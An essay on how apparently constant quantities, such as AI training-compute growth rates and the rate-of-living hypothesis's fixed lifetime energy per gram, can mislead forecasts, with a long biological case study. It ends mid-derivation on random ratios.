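# How appealing quantitative invariants mislead forecasts of AI progress

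## What a quantitative invariant is and how forecasts use it

A quantitative invariant is a number that someone claims stays the same across cases or over time. In physics, for example, a falling body near the Earth's surface gains speed at 9.8 metres per second every second, whatever it weighs, if air resistance is ignored. Researchers in less orderly fields have looked for similar constants. Biologists once proposed, in the rate-of-living hypothesis, that animals burn a fixed amount of energy per gram of body over a lifetime. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the yearly growth rate of the computation that developers use to train AI models, and on a few similar rates. To the extent that such a number stays constant, a forecaster can use it to predict a case nobody has observed yet, such as the lifespan of an unstudied animal or the date of a future machine.

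### Four kinds of constant

The simplest invariant is a constant ratio, y / x = c. Life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies why species differ in how they grow, breed and die, has several candidates, such as an animal's age at maturity divided by the length of its adult life. The years cancel, leaving a pure number that can be compared between a mouse and an elephant. Some analyses had suggested that such ratios were the same even across distantly related groups. Nee and colleagues (2005), in *The illusion of invariant quantities in life histories*, objected that the constancy might come from the method, because the analysts had in effect regressed variables against themselves. Savage, White and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on “The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories”*, answered that Nee and colleagues had confused two definitions of invariance, and that their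 null model (a simulation without the claimed law, run to see how often the pattern appears anyway) did not match the observed data.

The word "invariant" has at least two meanings. It can mean that nearly every case has the same value, or only that the value does not drift as size or time increases, however widely individual cases scatter around it. A forecaster predicting a particular case needs the first, stricter kind of invariant.

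When two quantities have a constant product, x · y = c, they trade off, so doubling one halves the other. The rate-of-living hypothesis has this form, with energy burned per gram per day as x, days lived as y, and energy burned per gram per lifetime as the constant c.

A constant exponent is a looser constraint than a constant ratio or product. In y = a · x^b, both the ratio and the product of x and y can vary, but multiplying x by k always multiplies y by k^b. Statistics By Jim, a website that teaches statistics, gives a standard example with 572 mammals, from a shrew of 4.2 grams to an eland of 562,000 grams. The exponent linking their resting energy use to their body mass is 0.7063, so a mammal ten times heavier than another burns about five times as much energy at rest (10^0.7063 ≈ 5.1).

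The most important invariant for AI is a constant growth rate, where a quantity grows by the same factor g every year (y = y₀ · g^t). *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

A constant ratio and a constant product are special cases of a constant exponent, with b equal to 1 and −1 respectively. Small departures from those values matter but are easy to miss. If the true exponent is 0.9 instead of 1, the ratio y / x falls by a factor of about three as x grows 100,000-fold, yet the two lines are hard to tell apart on a plot that covers the whole range.

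### Descriptions, rules and derived constants

People can quote the same number and mean different things by it. One may be describing roughly how much a quantity grew in the data collected so far. Another may mean it as an empirical rule that she expects to hold outside that data. A third may have derived it from a known mechanism, and so can also state the conditions under which it should hold.

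A description of past growth can quickly become a rule for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) recommended summarizing recent growth as four- to fivefold a year, and in the next sentence recommended the same figure as a baseline for future growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. This is a sensible way to start a forecast, and the paper states the qualification plainly. But the baseline, unlike the summary, needs some reason to think that whatever drove the growth will continue to drive it.

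An unbroken record does not supply that reason by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives two generalisations: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Neither has an exception, and probably neither ever will. Yet someone rich and determined enough could cast a gold sphere that large, whereas a uranium sphere of that size would far exceed the critical mass at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Philosophers dispute what makes one of these a law and the other an accident, but in practice, someone who knows the mechanism behind a regularity knows when to stop trusting it. For example, the figure of 9.8 fails on the Moon, and the theory of gravity predicts both the failure and the value that replaces it.

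### Why logarithmic plots look tidy

Most evidence for invariants comes as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, each one order of magnitude above the last. If both axes are logarithmic, y = a · x^b becomes the straight line log y = log a + b · log x, whose slope b is the scaling exponent. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time, steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and a steeper slope means a shorter doubling time.

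Real points do not sit exactly on the line, and the difference between a measurement and the line's prediction is called the residual. R-squared is the share of the variation in the vertical variable that the line accounts for, so it is higher when the residuals are smaller as a group. For the 572 mammals, Statistics By Jim gives an R-squared of 94.3%. Even with a value that high, individual species can miss the line by a sizable percentage, because a residual on a logarithmic scale is a factor and not a fixed amount. Suppose that body mass among those species typically varies by one order of magnitude around its average. The typical residual would then be about 1.5-fold, and roughly a third of the species would miss the line by more than that. The line would distinguish shrews from elands very well but would do poorly with two animals of similar size.

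Residuals also help researchers check for confounders. A confounder is a third variable that drives two others and so makes them look directly linked. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because age drives both. A researcher can check this by taking each child's shoe size and vocabulary, subtracting the values that age predicts, and seeing whether the residuals are still correlated.

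Data that span many orders of magnitude tend to look orderly on logarithmic plots, almost regardless of what produced them. This is partly because the axis compresses errors. On an axis that covers ten orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of two shifts a point by 3% of the axis. A wider range also raises R-squared, even if the measurements are no more accurate. Suppose y is proportional to x, and measurements of y are typically off by a factor of two. If the values of x also typically vary by a factor of two, R-squared is about 0.5. If they typically vary by a factor of 30, it is about 0.96.

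A straight-line fit can also hide curvature. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that any smooth curve looks straight over a small enough stretch, and that on logarithmic axes this stretch can span several orders of magnitude. Shalizi drew 10,000 random numbers from a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and does not follow a power law (the formula with a constant exponent). When the largest 5,112 were plotted by how often values of each size occur, a straight line fit them with an R-squared of 0.962 over more than four orders of magnitude. In the same review's plot of real data on how many links political blogs receive, the points visibly bend, but a straight line still has an R-squared of 0.898.

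Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, responded to this complaint with a procedure that estimates the exponent properly, tests whether the data are plausible under the power law, and then compares the power law with rival curves. The usual shortcut is to fit a least-squares line through a histogram. When they tried this on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, one common version gave an estimate of 1.39. They then applied their procedure to twenty-four real datasets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws. Some passed, and for others the tests ruled the power law out. Their work is about how often values of each size occur, not about growth over time, but a straight line is weak evidence in both cases. Logarithmic axes are still the right ones for anything that grows by multiplication, as long as the reader looks at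 the residuals as well as the line.

### From a constant to a date

A constant growth rate becomes a forecast in one step. If a quantity doubles every T months, then after t months it has multiplied by 2^(t/T). Set that equal to the increase one is waiting for, solve for t, and the result is:

time to target = log₂(target / present level) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm of a growth factor is the number of doublings needed to reach it. A 1,000-fold rise needs about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That takes about five years if the doubling time is six months, and a little over eight years if it is ten months.

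The forecast is less sensitive to errors in the target than to errors in the doubling time. A forecaster who sets the target ten times too low misses only 3.3 doublings, or 20 months at the six-month pace, but if the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait is twice as long. The forecast depends just as much on the doubling time staying constant. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a month longer than the one before, the ten doublings take 105 months, almost nine years instead of five. If each takes half a month less than the one before, they take just over three years. The first two or three data points would look much the same in all these cases.

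The most famous forecast of this type comes from the electronics industry. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected the rate to stay "nearly constant" for a decade or more, and projected that the number would grow from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975, a little over ten doublings. The trend line went through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. To support the projection, Moore also calculated that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon with the manufacturing tolerances of the day, and argued that heat would not be an obstacle.

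Moore's projection came true. At a conference in 1975, he explained which engineering advances had made that possible and slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. At that rate, the next 1,000-fold rise would take twenty years instead of ten. According to the Computer History Museum, the prediction also became self-fulfilling because companies pushed their engineers to keep up with it. The later regularity of "Moore's law" is therefore partly due to the industry treating it as a target.

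### The AI quantities, and why a single rate appeals

Forecasts of AI apply the same arithmetic to three quantities. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's dashboard reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. "Frontier" needs a definition each time, because the dashboard tracks the five largest models, while Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used the ten with the most training compute at their release.

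Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from an old method to a new one as a function f(C), such that training with the new method on C / f(C) operations matches the performance of the old method on C operations. Under this definition, the gain can vary with C and need not be a single number.

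Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. This calculation is a simplification because it treats the efficiency gain as equal at every scale, as Anson Ho acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

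A growth rate is appealing because it is a single number that is easy to remember and repeat, and anyone with a calculator can turn it into a date. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* retells it, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 timeline forecast came down to dividing a gap in computation by a growth rate. With a rate, forecasters also seem not to need to know the causes. Leopold Aschenbrenner openly argued this way in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, published in June 2024, claiming that individual discoveries look random but their sum is predictable. He wrote that finding it plausible that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

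The essay's two main trendlines show compute and efficiency each growing by half an order of magnitude a year. Together they give a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years, but the essay's headline figure is roughly 100,000. The extra factor of ten has to come from something beyond those two trends, such as the larger computing clusters that the essay calls plausible. To judge whether those clusters will be built, the reader still has to ask about money, chips and factories.

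Those causes can change a rate quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A 1,000-fold rise in quarterly sales would take under four years at the 2023 pace and seven and a half years at the later one.

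## How the rate-of-living hypothesis arose

Biologists have had more than a century to check the rate-of-living hypothesis, far longer than anyone has had to check a growth rate in AI. The hypothesis began with the German physiologist Max Rubner, who measured the energy that animals take in as food and give off as heat. By 1894 he had established that energy is conserved in living bodies, according to Rothschuh's biographical article *Rubner, Max*. An animal's energy use could therefore be added up over its lifetime.

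### Rubner's totals

Rubner already knew that small animals burn more energy per kilogram than large ones. He explained this by the surface law, which holds that an animal's resting heat production is proportional to its skin area. *The Regulation Of Temperature Part 2*, a chapter from the American physiologist Graham Lusk's nutrition textbook, compares a 128-kilogram pig with an 18-gram mouse. The mouse produces eleven times as much heat per kilogram, but only 10% more per square metre of skin. Rabbits fit less well, at 776 kilocalories per square metre against the pig's 1,078, though the figure rises to 917 if the area of the ears is excluded.

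Rubner looked first at growth. For seven mammals, he calculated how much energy a newborn uses, per kilogram, while it doubles its weight. A rabbit takes 6 days to do this and a horse takes 60, but all seven totals fell between 3,754 and 5,066 kilocalories. A human baby takes 180 days and uses 28,864 kilocalories. Rubner proposed a law of constant energy expenditure, with humans as the exception, and then asked whether something similar was true of the rest of an animal's life.

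Rubner published his answer in 1908 and returned to it the following year in a short book, *Kraft und Stoff im Haushalte der Natur*. Rubner (1909) argued that a law of nature requires average lifespans, because the longest life on record is a rarity. He found usable averages only for humans and five other animals, and admitted that even those were open to objection. He then calculated how much energy each species would use at rest between the end of growth and death. The daily figures below are his totals divided by the number of days in that period.

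| Species | Weight (kg) | Years of life after growth | Resting energy use (kcal per kg per day) | Total after growth (kcal per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 450 | 30 | 15 | 163,900 |
| Cattle | 450 | 26 | 15 | 141,090 |
| Dog | 22 | 9 | 50 | 164,000 |
| Cat | 3 | 8 | 77 | 223,800 |
| Guinea pig | 0.6 | 6 | 121 | 265,000 |
| Human | 60 | 60 | 33 | 725,800 |

The five animals average 191,600 kilocalories per kilogram, or about 800 kilojoules per gram. This understandably impressed people. A guinea pig weighs 1/750 as much as a horse and burns energy eight times as fast per kilogram, yet the highest of the five totals is only 1.9 times the lowest. Rubner claimed only that a kilogram of animal uses "approximately similar" amounts of energy over its life.

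However, the remaining differences do not look entirely random. The cat and the guinea pig average 60% more than the horse and the cattle. Rubner attributed this to uncertain ages, especially for the smaller animals. He may have been right, but five species are too few to tell a measurement error from a real trend with size. The energy measurements were also inconsistent because, as Whitfield explains in *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006), physiologists of that generation had no standard procedure. They tried to measure animals that had fasted, but a rat empties its stomach sooner than a dog does, and a cow never really stops digesting.

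The human total is nearly four times the animals' average. If people had the same total as the other five species, they would reach it within 16 years of finishing growth and die at about 36. Rubner assumed a human lifespan of 80, which was longer than the average in 1909. But even a lifespan of 50 would give a total of about 363,000, almost twice the animals' average.

Rubner did not count this against his rule. He put humans in a class of their own, as he had done with growth, and concluded that human living substance is hardier than that of other animals. He even thought the difference was important for understanding human ancestry. This is an awkward exemption, because by his own account human lifespans were better known than those of animals. English-speaking students learned of the exemption along with the rule, since Lusk's *The Elements Of The Science Of Nutrition* reprinted the comparison.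 (Lusk's table has 775,770 for humans and 169,900 for horses. The figure for horses is probably a misprint, as it does not fit the average of 191,600 that Lusk also gives.)

Rubner warned against mechanically extending the rule to other kinds of animals, since hibernating mammals slow down for months and the metabolism of cold-blooded animals depends on the weather. He noted that a silk moth uses barely a tenth as much energy over its life as a mammal.

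Rubner also suggested a cause: living matter might be able to break down food only a limited number of times before it is exhausted. He imagined that each cell contains a few elements that rebuild worn material. Accidents occasionally destroy some of these elements, the cell cannot replace them, and old age sets in when too few are left. He offered this only as one way to imagine the process.

### From a correlation to a cause

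To show that burning energy shortens life, researchers have to change an animal's metabolic rate and measure the effect on its lifespan; comparing species is not enough. In 1916, Jacques Loeb and John Northrop found that fruit flies live much longer in the cold than in the heat, as Hulbert recounts in *Metabolism and longevity* (2010). This looked like such an experiment because heat speeds up a fly's metabolism, but heat also speeds up most other chemical reactions in a fly, including any that do damage without using much energy.

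The American biologist Raymond Pearl gave the hypothesis its name. *The rate of living* (Pearl, 1928) expands three lectures he gave in London the year before, mostly about fruit flies. The Spectator's review, *Lives of Flies and Men* (1928), describes the main experiments. Pearl raised normal flies and a mutant strain with stunted wings, some with food and some without. The mutants died much younger than the normal flies when fed, but both strains lived equally long when starved. Clipping the wings of normal flies made little difference to their lifespan, so the mutants' stunted wings did not explain their early deaths. Pearl then crossed the two strains, and in later generations the flies with one original strain's wing type also had a lifespan like that strain's.

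Those results are good evidence that flies inherit some of their longevity, and that the environment determines how much of that inherited potential they reach. They provide little evidence about energy, because Pearl compared survival.

The work on cantaloupe seedlings bore more directly on the hypothesis. In *The growth of seedlings of the canteloup Cucumis melo*, Pearl, Miner and Winsor (1928) reported on seedlings grown without light or outside food, so that each had only what was stored in its seed. Those that sprouted fastest died soonest. The Spectator's reviewer objected that seeds from the same melon still differ genetically, so some seedlings may simply have been precocious.

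A more basic difficulty is that the experiment has a limit on lifetime energy use built into it. A seedling in the dark has a fixed store of energy, so it runs out sooner if it uses that store faster. An animal that eats can replace the energy it burns, and the hypothesis was supposed to establish whether such an animal also has a lifetime limit.

Pearl then extended the argument to people. English mortality tables showed that men in exceptionally laborious trades died earlier than men with easier jobs, and he took this as more evidence that hard living shortens life. The reviewer replied that men who could get easier jobs would take them, so those left in the hardest trades may have been less vigorous to begin with. He was favourable overall, but complained that Pearl leapt "too easily the gulf between men and flies" and suggested trying rats or mice first.

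Rubner had found a rough numerical pattern in five mammals and warned against stretching it. After Pearl, it had become a causal claim about plants, insects and people. *Living Fast, Dying When?* (Speakman, Selman and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea's appeal to the industrial revolution, when people saw that machines wear out sooner if they run faster.

### A law and then a mechanism

In the 1930s the hypothesis gained what looked like a mathematical law. The physiologist Max Kleiber reexamined the surface law in *Body Size and Metabolism* (1932). The surface law held that heat production is proportional to skin area, and so rises with body mass to the power of 2/3. Kleiber's rule puts the exponent at 3/4 instead, though biologists went on arguing about the exact value. With an exponent of 3/4, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another burns 1,000 times as much energy in total, and a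 tenth as much per gram.

Speakman and colleagues describe how researchers noticed that lifespan rises with body mass by almost the same exponent, about a quarter, as energy use per gram falls. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another should therefore live about ten times as long and use energy at a tenth of the rate per gram, so the lifetime total per gram is about the same. Rubner's five rough totals now seemed to follow from two formulas that covered mammals from mice to elephants. Heart rate falls with body mass in much the same way, which led to the popular idea that every animal gets a fixed number of heartbeats. Speakman and colleagues give the number as 955,787,040, though they have a low opinion of the idea.

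The formulas were still only descriptions, because nobody could derive the 3/4 exponent. Kleiber leaned towards explaining it as an average of several effects, but Whitfield reports that this idea never won much support, and that Kleiber seems to have valued his rule mainly for working out how much to feed an animal. Other biologists measured slices of liver, whole organs and single cells to find out where the slowdown in large animals comes from, but their results were inconclusive. Biologists could use the rule to estimate how fast an animal of a given weight should burn energy, but it had nothing to do with ageing and didn't explain why burning energy should kill the animal.

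Denham Harman, a chemist turned physician, proposed a reason in the 1950s. Free radicals are molecules or atoms with an unpaired electron, which makes most of them highly reactive. According to Hulbert, researchers showed in 1954 that living cells contain free radicals, with the highest levels in the most metabolically active tissues. In *Aging*, a report for the US Atomic Energy Commission, Harman (1955) began from the premise that the cycle of growth, decline and death is "a more or less direct function of the metabolic rate". In the journal version, Harman (1956) proposed that free radicals from normal metabolism damage the cell's own components and that this damage contributes to ageing.

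If that is right, a constant lifetime total follows. Suppose that an animal burns x units of energy per gram per day, that each unit causes an amount of damage k, and that the animal dies when the damage per gram reaches D. It then lives for D / (k · x) days. Multiplying this by x gives its lifetime energy use per gram, D / k, which does not depend on its metabolic rate.

The derivation also needs two assumptions that Harman's theory does not imply. D / k is the same for every species only if all of them suffer equal damage per unit of energy and can tolerate equal amounts of damage. A species with better repair or cleaner chemistry would have a larger D / k, even if free radicals caused its aging.

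Few people seem to have distinguished the rate-of-living theory from Harman's free-radical theory at first. Sohal and Allen's 1986 review, *Relationship Between Oxygen Metabolism, Aging and Development*, started with the rate-of-living theory and went on from there to free radicals. Biologists later widened Harman's theory to include other reactive forms of oxygen and renamed it the oxidative-stress theory. In 2010 Hulbert called this the most widely accepted explanation of ageing and noted that it rests on a link between metabolic rate and lifespan.

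### The strong and weak forms

By then the phrase "rate of living" covered two different claims. The strong claim is that every species uses the same amount of energy per gram over a lifetime. The weak claim is only that a faster metabolism shortens life, by an amount that may differ between species.

The strong form is the quantitative invariant and makes numerical predictions, while the weak form predicts only a direction. If Rubner's average is the constant, a guinea pig should live 4.3 years after it stops growing, and cattle should live 35. Rubner's figures for these were 6 and 26 years.

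A single species with a clearly different lifetime total would refute the strong form, and by Rubner's own figures humans are such a species, so the strong form never held without an exception. Unusual species would not refute the weak form, because their members might still die sooner if they burned energy faster. The weak form would be in doubt if animals with a raised metabolism lived as long as others of their species, or longer.

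The strong form, together with the usual explanation for it, depends on several premises:

- Resting metabolism has to be a fair guide to everything an animal spends, or at least the same share of it in every species. Rubner used resting values to make the species comparable, and noted that physical work would raise the true totals.
- Recorded lifespans have to reflect how fast animals age. Rubner insisted on averages, but later researchers mostly used the longest known life, so the "constant" is not even the same quantity in both cases.
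- The total has to stay the same among animals of equal size. If two mammals weigh the same and one burns energy twice as fast, it should live half as long. A line from mice to elephants does not show whether it does.
- The species in the sample have to be typical. Rubner had five, all domestic, whereas a later survey covered 164 mammals.
- Each species has to count as separate evidence, even though related species inherit both their metabolism and their lifespan from common ancestors.
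- Any exception needs an explanation that does more than exempt it. Rubner's hardier human protoplasm was a new name for the discrepancy, since his only evidence for it was that people live so long.
- Burning energy has to be what wears the body out, so that an animal made to burn twice as much would live half as long.

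## When two quantities both depend on a third

Large mammals burn less energy per gram than small ones and live longer. Those two facts are enough to make lifetime energy use per gram roughly constant, even if burning energy has no effect on lifespan. Body mass is then a confounder, and multiplying the formulas that relate it to energy use per gram and to lifespan shows how it produces the constant.

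### How the exponents cancel

Let M be body mass. Energy use per gram per day falls in proportion to M^(−p), where estimates of p run from about 0.2 to 0.33. Lifespan rises in proportion to M^q, where estimates of q run from about 0.15 to 0.3. Lifetime energy use per gram is the product of the two:

a · M^(−p) × b · M^q = a · b · M^(q − p)

If p and q are equal, mass cancels and the product is the constant a · b. The product can also look constant when p and q are close but not equal. If p is 0.25 and q is 0.30, for example, the product grows as mass to the power 0.05. A one-tonne bull is 200,000 times heavier than a 5-gram shrew. It uses energy 21 times more slowly per gram and lives 39 times as long, so it uses only 1.8 times as much energy per gram over its lifetime. Ordinary differences between species could easily hide a trend that weak.

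But the published exponents do not guarantee such a close match. If p were 0.33 and q were 0.15, both within the range of estimates, the bull's lifetime total would be one-ninth of the shrew's.

Nothing in this derivation depends on damage or ageing, so it works equally well for anything else that changes with size at the right rate. Speakman and colleagues give the example of food intake per kilogram, which falls with body size with an exponent of about −0.29. By the same arithmetic, every mammal eats 2,537 megajoules per kilogram over its life, or about 50 tonnes of food for an 80-kilogram person. They also mention an enzyme that helps process the amino acid glutamate. Its activity is higher in larger animals, so it correlates strongly with lifespan, although nobody has a reason to think it affects ageing.

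Body mass could influence metabolism and lifespan by separate routes, neither of which requires energy use to shorten life. A large animal has less skin per gram through which to lose heat. Speakman and colleagues calculate that an elephant with a mouse's metabolic rate per gram would need skin hotter than boiling water to get rid of the heat. Lifespan may depend on size because of predators. Most small animals get eaten young, so there is little evolutionary benefit in devoting resources to repairs that would keep their bodies working for decades. Biologists call this idea the disposable soma hypothesis.

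A null model shows how convincing the resulting correlation can be. Suppose that mass sets the average metabolic rate and lifespan, with p and q both at 0.25, and that individual species deviate from each average independently, typically by a factor of 1.5. If nearly all the species fall within a 200,000-fold range of mass, metabolic rate per gram will account for about 60% of the variation in lifespan on logarithmic axes, even though it accounts for none of the variation among animals of the same size.

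### Comparing animals of the same size

That difference suggests subtracting what body mass predicts from both metabolic rate and lifespan, then testing whether the residuals are related. If energy use matters, species with a high metabolism for their size should die early for their size. Under the strong form of the rate-of-living hypothesis, doubling metabolism should halve lifespan, so a plot of the logarithmic residuals should have a slope of −1.

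Resting metabolism is a poor measure of energy use for this test. In 73 species of small mammal, it made up only 35% of daily energy expenditure on average, and daily expenditure ranged from 1.4 to 8 times resting expenditure. For example, a kangaroo rat and a marsupial mouse of similar weight both burn about 16 kilojoules a day at rest, but in the wild the kangaroo rat burns 34 and the marsupial mouse burns 72.

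Biologists can use doubly labelled water, which contains unusual isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen, to measure how much energy a free-living animal burns each day. The labelled hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the labelled oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. From the difference between the two rates of loss, biologists can calculate how much carbon dioxide the animal has produced and estimate its energy use.

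Speakman and colleagues found only a few small mammals with both this measurement and a reliable maximum lifespan (13 species according to their abstract, but 12 in their table and graph). Residual energy expenditure was negatively related to residual lifespan and accounted for 76% of its variation. The relationship remained after they corrected for shared ancestry. They concluded that "Small mammals that live fast really do die young". If body mass were the whole explanation, there should have been no relationship.

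This is evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, but it depends heavily on a few species and one assumption. Four bats have the longest lives for their size, and a shrew has both the highest expenditure and the shortest life. The bats and a marmot hibernate, but the energy measurements came from summer. The researchers halved the summer figures for these five species to get a yearly average, assuming that they hibernate for half the year and burn essentially nothing during that time.

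Some reduction is clearly right, but the result depends heavily on the exact amount. Halving the little brown bat's energy expenditure takes it from almost exactly what its 8-gram mass predicts to half that, while its lifespan is almost 15 times the prediction. If the same calculation uses the summer figures for all five hibernators, the share of variation explained falls from 76% to about 50%. The relationship is still negative, but it is less impressive for a sample of 12 species.

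The data also conflict with the strong form. The slope between the residuals is about −1.6, so a species with double the expected energy expenditure has about a third of the expected lifespan, whereas a fixed energy allowance per gram would give it half. Lifetime energy use per gram ranges from 1,480 kilojoules in the marmot to 16,410 in the little brown bat. Speakman and colleagues put the likely errors at 3–5% for energy expenditure, 5% for body mass and at most about 20% for lifespan, much too small to explain an 11-fold range. "Live fast, die young" can therefore be true as a tendency even though each gram has no fixed energy allowance.

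Speakman repeated the test in 2005 with more species. Residual lifespan was again negatively related to residual daily energy expenditure, but it had no significant relationship with residual resting metabolism. A supporter of the hypothesis can reasonably say that daily expenditure is the relevant quantity, since animals do not spend their lives at rest. But Rubner's totals and the later "mouse-to-elephant" calculations, which made the constant famous, used resting metabolism, the quantity that failed the residual test.

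Even the result for daily expenditure does not establish a cause, because subtracting the effect of body mass removes one confounder but may leave others. A small mammal that forages constantly in the open might both burn more energy and face more predators than one that spends the day in a cave. Natural selection could then give the forager a shorter potential lifespan, even if its metabolism did no harm. Residuals are also less informative when the possible causes move closely together, as training compute and calendar time do in AI.

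### Raising energy use by experiment

Experiments can avoid these problems by changing energy use within one species, and some of the results support the hypothesis. In one experiment that Speakman and colleagues review, biologists took prey out of kestrels' nest boxes through a hatch, so that the chicks kept begging and their parents kept hunting. The parents' energy expenditure rose by about 40%, and fewer of them returned the following spring. Most of the extra deaths seem to have come after the hard work was over, which suggests lasting physical damage and not just more accidents in flight. In another experiment, house flies kept in mazes of drinking straws or cardboard that prevented flight used much less oxygen and lived three times as long as flies that could fly.

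Most experiments with captive rodents contradict the idea that an animal has a fixed lifetime energy allowance. Researchers can raise a mammal's metabolism by keeping it in the cold, where it has to burn more energy to stay warm. In a 2009 experiment by Vaanholt and colleagues, mice that lived in the cold used 48% more energy than mice in normal housing and lived just as long. If mice had a fixed energy allowance, the cold mice's lives should have been about a third shorter.

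An earlier experiment gave a similar result in rats. In *Longevity of cold-exposed rats* (1986), Holloszy and Smith gradually accustomed male rats to standing in 23°C water for four hours a day, five days a week, and kept this up until the rats were 32 months old. They ate 44% more than the controls and lived 968 days on average, compared with 923. They also weighed less despite the extra food, so leanness may have offset some harm from the higher metabolism. But the offset would have had to be large and almost exactly the right size to leave lifespan unchanged.

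Exercise raises energy use in a different way. In *Exercising for Life?*, Vaanholt, Daan and colleagues (2010) used mice from lines that co-author Theodore Garland's laboratory had bred for 30 generations to run long distances on a wheel. They compared mice from these lines with wheels, mice from these lines without wheels, and mice from ordinary lines with wheels. In each group, the researchers left 60 mice undisturbed until death, except for cage cleaning and monthly weighing, and measured energy use in other mice.

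| Group | Energy use per gram | Median lifespan (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Running lines, with wheels | About 30% higher than in the other groups | 740 |
| Running lines, without wheels | Baseline | 733 |
| Ordinary lines, with wheels | About the same as baseline | 828 |

A fixed energy allowance would have cut the first group's median lifespan to about 564 days. The experiment would probably have detected an effect that large, since it detected the much smaller gap between the ordinary lines and the other two groups. That gap also counts against the hypothesis. The ordinary mice used about as much energy per gram as the mice without wheels but lived 95 days longer, so breeding affected lifespan in a way that energy use did not explain.

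Natural differences among mice can even run opposite to the hypothesis. Speakman and colleagues measured the energy use of 42 female mice and recorded how long each one lived. The mice that used the most energy lived the longest, with a 38% difference in average lifespan between the top and bottom quarters by energy use. They suggest that some of the energy an animal burns at rest goes to repair. Another explanation they offer is that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, may produce fewer free radicals when they waste some of that energy as heat. Either way, a kilojoule used for resting processes may have a different effect from one used for flight, which a single total obscures.

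Temperature is a further complication, as it was in Loeb and Northrop's work on fruit flies. Researchers can separate the effects of heat and metabolism in hamsters, because a warm-blooded animal needs to burn less energy when its surroundings are warm. In a 2022 study described by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, hamsters kept at about 32.5°C had a lower metabolism but a higher body temperature than hamsters kept at about 21°C. Lifespan was 41% shorter in the warmer males and 28% shorter in the warmer females, although the rate-of-living hypothesis predicts that animals with a lower metabolism live longer.

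The researchers then used small fans to cool the hamsters' bodies. This brought their lifespan back to that of the animals at 21°C without changing their metabolic rate. *Live Fast, Die Young?*, an announcement from SIAT, the Chinese institute where Speakman works, reports the same result in mice. In small rodents, then, heat can shorten life while metabolism falls. Flies may differ, but this makes it risky to treat the old fruit-fly experiments as evidence about energy.

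### Why large dogs die young

Dogs offer another way to separate size, metabolism and lifespan, because breeders have produced a wide range of sizes within one species. *Birth mass is the key to understanding the negative correlation between lifespan* (2016) compares 90 breeds. Larger dogs burn less energy per gram, with an exponent of −0.31, much as larger mammal species do. But their average lifespan falls with adult mass, with an exponent of −0.096, which is the opposite of what the rate-of-living hypothesis predicts.

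The two exponents now have the same sign, so they add rather than cancel. For a 4-kilogram Italian greyhound and a 70.5-kilogram St. Bernard, the fitted lines imply that the St. Bernard burns energy at 41% of the greyhound's rate per gram. If both dogs used the same energy per gram over a lifetime, the St. Bernard would live 2.4 times as long, but the lines put its lifespan at about three-quarters of the greyhound's. A gram of greyhound therefore uses more than three times as much energy over a lifetime as a gram of St. Bernard.

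The paper cites an analysis of mortality in 74 dog breeds which found that larger dogs age faster. This weakens the objection that dog breeds are artificial and that some may die early from inherited diseases that have little to do with ageing. The apparent constant across mammal species thus depends on larger species tending to live longer, and it disappears when that relationship reverses, as it does among dogs.

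The researchers proposed that growth is responsible. Large-breed puppies are born at a smaller fraction of their adult weight, so they have more growing to do and, in the researchers' model, less energy left to repair damage. Metabolism still causes damage in this model, but lifetime energy use per gram can differ between breeds. The model predicts that these differences are proportional to differences in the ratio of birth mass to adult mass. This prediction fit the data well, with an average R-squared of 0.74 for males and 0.84 for females.

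However, this test is also confounded. The researchers calculated each breed's energy use from adult mass with a general formula for dogs, rather than measuring it, and then multiplied by lifespan. Adult mass is also the denominator of the birth ratio. Both quantities fall as adult mass rises, so they would correlate even if growth had no effect on ageing. The growth explanation may well be right, but a high R-squared here is weak evidence for it. A better test would measure energy use directly and compare breeds with the same adult weight but different birth weights.

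### Invariants from random numbers

Nee and colleagues showed in 2005 that this problem can arise even without a separate third variable. They considered life-history ratios, such as a young mammal's weight at weaning divided by its mother's weight. Biologists had tested whether such ratios were constant by plotting one quantity against the other on logarithmic axes. They took a slope of 1 as evidence that the ratio was constant, and a high R-squared made the evidence look strong.

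Let x be the mother's weight and y the weaning weight. The offspring is lighter than its mother, so y = c · x, where c is somewhere between 0 and 1. Now suppose that c is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The ratio is then about as far from constant as it can be without favouring any value. Taking natural logarithms gives:

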